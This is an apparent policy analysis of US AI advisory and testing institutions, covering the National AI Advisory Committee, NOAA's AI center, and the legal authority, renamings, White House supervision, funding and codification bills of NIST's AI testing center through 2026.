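The advisory committee's influence on AI education policy is harder to judge. In April 2025, three months after the committee's ten-priority report, Trump signed an order that set up a task force on AI education and a national challenge for students and teachers (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). The order resembles what the advisory committee had proposed, but many other groups also wanted AI education, and there is no evidence that the report influenced the order.

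### The committee since January 2025

The National AI Advisory Committee was not among the many advisory committees the Trump administration closed in 2025. Commerce decided that 14 of its discretionary committees had fulfilled their purposes and ended them effective February 28, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*. The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* reported that Commerce published the formal notice on June 10, citing an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. Four more Commerce committees ended on September 30, 2025, when the President did not renew them. In September 2026, the department still listed the National AI Advisory Committee and did not mark it as terminated.

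NIST has also kept asking for members. Its *Request for Nominations for Members to Serve* (2025), published in April, listed the Advisory Committee among ten "existing" committees. In a later call, NIST added that members might be asked to advise on topics in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which suggests that officials had at least considered using the committee for their own program.

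It is doubtful that the committee has enough members to function. The first 27 received three-year terms, which would have run out around April 2025 unless the Secretary reappointed them. The four appointed in September 2024 have terms that run to September 2027, but even if all four are still serving, they would on their own fall short of the charter's minimum of nine. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a web page updated on July 22, 2026, shows no scheduled meetings and has no membership list, which readers must request by email. If the committee has not met since January 2025, Commerce has failed to follow its own charter.

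The three-yearly report is probably not overdue, though this depends on which reports count. The second was due by January 1, 2025, if the three years run from the original deadline, or by May 2026 if they run from the first report's actual date. The year-two report of May 2024 would satisfy either deadline. If it counts, the next is due in May 2027, or in January 2028 if the ten-priority report counts as well. To qualify, a report must go to ten committees of Congress as well as the President, and there is no public sign that Commerce sent either one. If it sent neither, the committee has missed its deadline. In any case, the committee could not prepare the next report without enough members.

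### The argument over advisory committees

In a statement to NPR, the White House said the closed committees "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective," but it did not explain individual decisions. Michigan Public carried NPR's story, *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, in August 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 committees that science agencies ended in 2025.

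Former advisers and officials answer that outsiders notice what officials miss and can tell them things they would rather not hear. Juan Meza, a mathematician at the University of California, Merced, recalled a committee that advised Energy Department leaders against an investment in supercomputers, and the leaders reluctantly agreed. Carrie Wolinetz, a former official at the National Institutes of Health, said advisers raised practical problems she would not have thought of from inside government. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, an astrophysicist who advised NASA, saw value even in rejected advice because it put the experts' view on the public record.

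The Advisory Committee's history offers support both for reviving it and for leaving it idle. Its influence is hard to demonstrate, and the President can also get advice from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025 and which covers technology policy broadly. But nearly all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of large technology companies, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). Congress required the Advisory Committee to hear from civil rights and disability groups as well, and a panel of executives would find it difficult to replace the committee's work on police use of AI. Leaving the committee idle also saves only $750,000 a year and two staff positions.

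### NOAA's AI center

Section 5303 concerns NOAA's own use of AI. The center's tasks include coordinating research, setting data standards, keeping a central repository of AI applications, training staff, and forming partnerships with companies and universities. It must also help turn research into working tools and prepare NOAA's data for use in AI systems. Preparing the data matters outside the agency too, because developers need long, consistent records of past weather to train AI weather models.

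The center's $10 million authorization covered only fiscal year 2021, which had begun on October 1, 2020. It came too late to shape that year's budget because Congress had passed the main spending law in December, days before the 2020 Act took effect. NOAA still set up the NOAA Center for Artificial Intelligence, whose early work included training materials and efforts to make environmental data easier to use in machine learning.

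The duty to have a center did not expire with the authorization. But section 5303 sets no minimum staff or budget, so NOAA could shrink the center a great deal and still comply.

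## The Act as legal basis for the government's AI testing center

The 2020 Act requires NOAA to have an AI center but does not require one at NIST. Since 2023, however, NIST has housed the government's main office for testing advanced AI models (the Center), and it has cited the 2020 Act as authority for the Center's work. The Center began as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

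### What section 22A permits

The most important powers are in section 22A(b), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020). Under it, the NIST director "may" support measurement research, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. Congress listed nine areas this work can include. One is safety and robustness, which covers verification, security, control, and a system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks. Another is auditing methods and benchmarks, including benchmarks for "safety assurance." The last is any other area the director considers critical to trustworthy AI.

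The director may also sign contracts, grants and cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together and share resources. These must further the purposes of "this division." The phrase is out of place because it refers to a division of the defense act, while section 22A is in NIST's own statute. The Code's editors note that it "probably means" the 2020 Act.

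These powers clearly cover developing tests for AI models, but it is less clear whether they cover testing one company's unreleased model to find out if it could help someone build a weapon. A strict reader could argue that Congress meant to authorize only the development of testing methods. The powers probably do extend to testing particular models, because researchers cannot develop a good benchmark without trying it on real systems, and the director can add areas to the list. Courts may never decide the question, since companies that volunteer for testing have little reason to sue.

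The mandatory parts of section 22A protect the Center less than they seem to, because Congress gave the duties on standards and bias testing to NIST as a whole. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) divided its AI work between the Center and the much older Information Technology Laboratory. If Commerce closed the Center and left the standards work to the laboratory, it could still claim to meet every mandatory duty in the section.

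### Which authorities NIST relies on

In January 2026 the Center asked the public for information on securing AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. In the notice, NIST (2026) cited section 22A(b) for its research on the safety and robustness of AI systems. It added that the request was "consistent with" older functions in section 272 of title 15, such as compiling data and helping industry improve product quality. NIST therefore treated the 2020 Act as the specific authority and its older functions as support. But a request for comments needs little legal authority, so the notice is only modest evidence of how NIST would justify confidential tests of a company's model.

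NIST's older powers are broad. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists section 272 as part of the agency's basic authority in a table of its powers, alongside separate laws on reference data and voluntary product standards. NIST was testing commercial face recognition software before section 22A existed.

The Center's outside partnerships also have a legal basis older than the Act. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST announced a consortium to support the new institute and required members to sign a cooperative research and development agreement. Organizations that could not legally sign one could join under a different agreement if NIST allowed it. More than 280 organizations took part, according to a later NIST notice. Section 22A mentions cooperative research and development agreements by name, but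 federal laboratories have had a general power to sign them since the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986.

In 2024 NIST made separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not make testing transparent to the public or include every leading developer. It describes the wider federal approach as a mix of voluntary evaluations, industry partnerships, and agencies' existing authorities.

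NIST could probably run most of the Center's programs without the 2020 Act. But Congress explicitly approved research on AI safety in the Act, which makes it harder to argue that NIST has exceeded its mandate.

### Why the Center outlasted the order behind it

Two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, the government announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended, according to NIST (2023). The announcement, which Fierce Network published as *NIST seeks collaborators for consortium supporting AI safety*, described the institute and its consortium as part of NIST's response to the order. The order directed NIST to write guidelines and make testing environments available, but it did not create an institute. NIST planned for the institute to work with other agencies to evaluate AI capabilities and risks,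 and to share testing methods with allied countries.

The compulsory part of the order required companies developing certain powerful models to report to the government on training and testing. As the Congressional Research Service explains, that requirement used the Defense Production Act, a separate law that gives the President powers over industry for national defense. The requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

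The Center could survive because the revocation withdrew a presidential instruction but left NIST's statutory powers in place. Trump's replacement order called for a review of everything agencies had done under the old one. Officials could have closed the institute without violating section 22A, but they kept it and changed its purpose.

Commerce renamed the Center in June 2025 and made it industry's main contact in government for AI testing and joint research, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy. Its new tasks included developing guidelines on the security of AI systems and making voluntary agreements with developers. By March 2026, its focus areas included spreading AI through the American economy, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. In May 2026, NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and widened its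 research goals, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026).

The Center received its third name in autumn 2026, around the time of Trump's executive order on "super intelligence," his preferred term for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Trump issued the order on September 29 alongside an accord with industry. Commerce could rename the Center both times without a vote in Congress because no statute contains the Center's name or mission.

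### What a discretionary center can lose

Section 22A does not require the Center to have a director, disclose its agreements or publish its results, and events in 2026 affected all three. In April the White House removed the Center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May Commerce took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped the Center from publishing its assessments of AI models.

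By November the Center still had no permanent leader. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the Center's acting director, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress had started asking in August why the assessments had stopped. Two former officials told the news agency that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

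A month earlier, a related account in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior Center officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the Center about six months before, so the White House did not simply take it over against the department's wishes. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the Center.

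Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, including those about cyberattacks or biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Supporters of the closer tie think it could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

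The supporters' argument about influence has some merit. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the Center appears to have tested the restricted technology days beforehand, but Transformer reported that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. Presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce was a reason to bring the Center's leaders closer to decision-makers.

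The critics' main argument is the lack of published results. Some findings, such as a working method of attack, should stay secret. But without any public assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have changed the Center's conclusions or ignored them. The Associated Press calls the Center an "independent" division of Commerce, yet no statute protects its independence. The Secretary of Commerce answers to the President, so White House supervision is probably lawful even if it makes the results harder to trust.

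### Powers the Act does not give

The 2020 Act does not let the Center demand access to a model, require a license before release, or punish a company that ignores its findings. A company that refuses testing may lose the government's expertise and goodwill, but it does not violate section 22A. Commerce's export controls, including those it placed on Mythos and Fable, are based on other law.

The White House kept testing voluntary in its June 2026 order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed the government to design a framework for developers to offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations.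 Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the system. Under the order, the section on model testing cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

This approach may work while the leading developers cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The Center cannot close any of these gaps under section 22A.

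### The bills to codify the Center

Codifying the Center would mean writing it into statute, so that a later administration could not legally abolish it without Congress. A bipartisan House task force on AI made similar recommendations in the previous Congress, according to the news site MeriTalk. Three proposals from 2026 differ in how much they would add to what the Center already does.

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would add section 22B to NIST's founding statute, after section 22A, and require the NIST director to establish the Center within 90 days. The Center would have 17 functions, including supporting adversarial tests of AI systems and examining safeguards against chemical and biological threats. It would assess systems using information that is public or that companies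 provide voluntarily. The bill would also require a consortium, which the NIST director would have to consult at least every three months.

Representative Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would add the Center to the 2020 Act as a new section 5304. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) focuses more on security. The Center would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, and developers could agree to classified or unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. If a company supplied information for this work, federal, state and local governments could not use it to regulate the company's related activities.

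The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, goes furthest. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released it on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). One section would move the Center out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and have it license and oversee the organizations that audit AI models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

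| | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the Center | NIST, under a new section 22B | NIST, under a new section 5304 of the 2020 Act | Commerce, outside NIST |
| Main role | Voluntary best practices and testing methods | Voluntary security evaluations and support for standards | Also licensing and overseeing auditors |
| Money authorized for the Center | No sum in section 22B | $20 million a year, fiscal years 2027–2032 | $100 million |
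| Power over AI developers | No new enforcement power | No regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power | Developers must have a licensed auditor |
| Latest known status | Introduced in 2026 | Approved in committee, June 2026 | Not introduced as a whole |

H.R. 9363 would address some of the weaknesses that became clear in 2026. Commerce would have to appoint a director within three months, and it could not rename the Center without Congress. But the director would still choose whether to publish evaluations, and the administration could still dismiss the director. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which would formalize part of the new relationship with the White House. S. 3952 would require the Center to publish security tools and guidelines but not its evaluations of particular models.

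Section 5304 of the House bill would expire five years after enactment, although the bill authorizes money for six fiscal years. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last of those fiscal years. Section 22B of the Senate bill has no end date.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in June, according to Roll Call, but there is no sign of a vote by the full House. Transformer reports that the Great American AI Act has stalled because its draft would override more state AI laws than most Democrats will accept. Its sponsors are now trying to pass parts of it separately. One is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces to the draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon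 Advance, 2026) reports that the bill would set national rules on audits and incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models.

Congress enacted the 2020 Act as part of an annual defense bill, and it could put the Center into law the same way. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill for fiscal year 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version. It is unclear whether either version has a provision on the Center. Any of these bills that is not law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

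### The money and the end dates

Section 22A authorized up to roughly $391 million over five years for all of NIST's work under the section, including the Framework. Congress funds NIST's laboratories mainly through one large account, so it is hard to tell how much of the authorized money NIST received for this work.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for fiscal year 2026, Roll Call reported. That is about a ninth of the $93.7 million that section 22A authorized for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2025. Transformer put the Center's 2026 total at about $15 million, because the Center also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years. Its British counterpart gets about eight times the Center's annual $10 million, according to the Associated Press.

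A larger budget has some support in both parties. Kratsios told lawmakers in January that the Center would benefit from more resources, and Obernolte thought it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the $20 million in H.R. 9363 to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer also reported that a House rule kept the bill's authorization from going above $20 million.

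The funding authorization in section 22A expired on September 30, 2025, at the end of fiscal year 2025. NIST can therefore no longer cite a target in the section when it asks for money. NIST kept its duties and powers, however, and the lapse did not stop Congress from appropriating money for the Center the following year. Congress often funds programs whose authorizations have expired.

NIST will keep its AI duties and its permission to test after the Initiative ends on January 1, 2031, unless Congress repeals them. The expiry could still raise a question about the section's contracting power, which Congress tied to the purposes of the 2020 Act. NIST could avoid that question by using its older power to sign research agreements.
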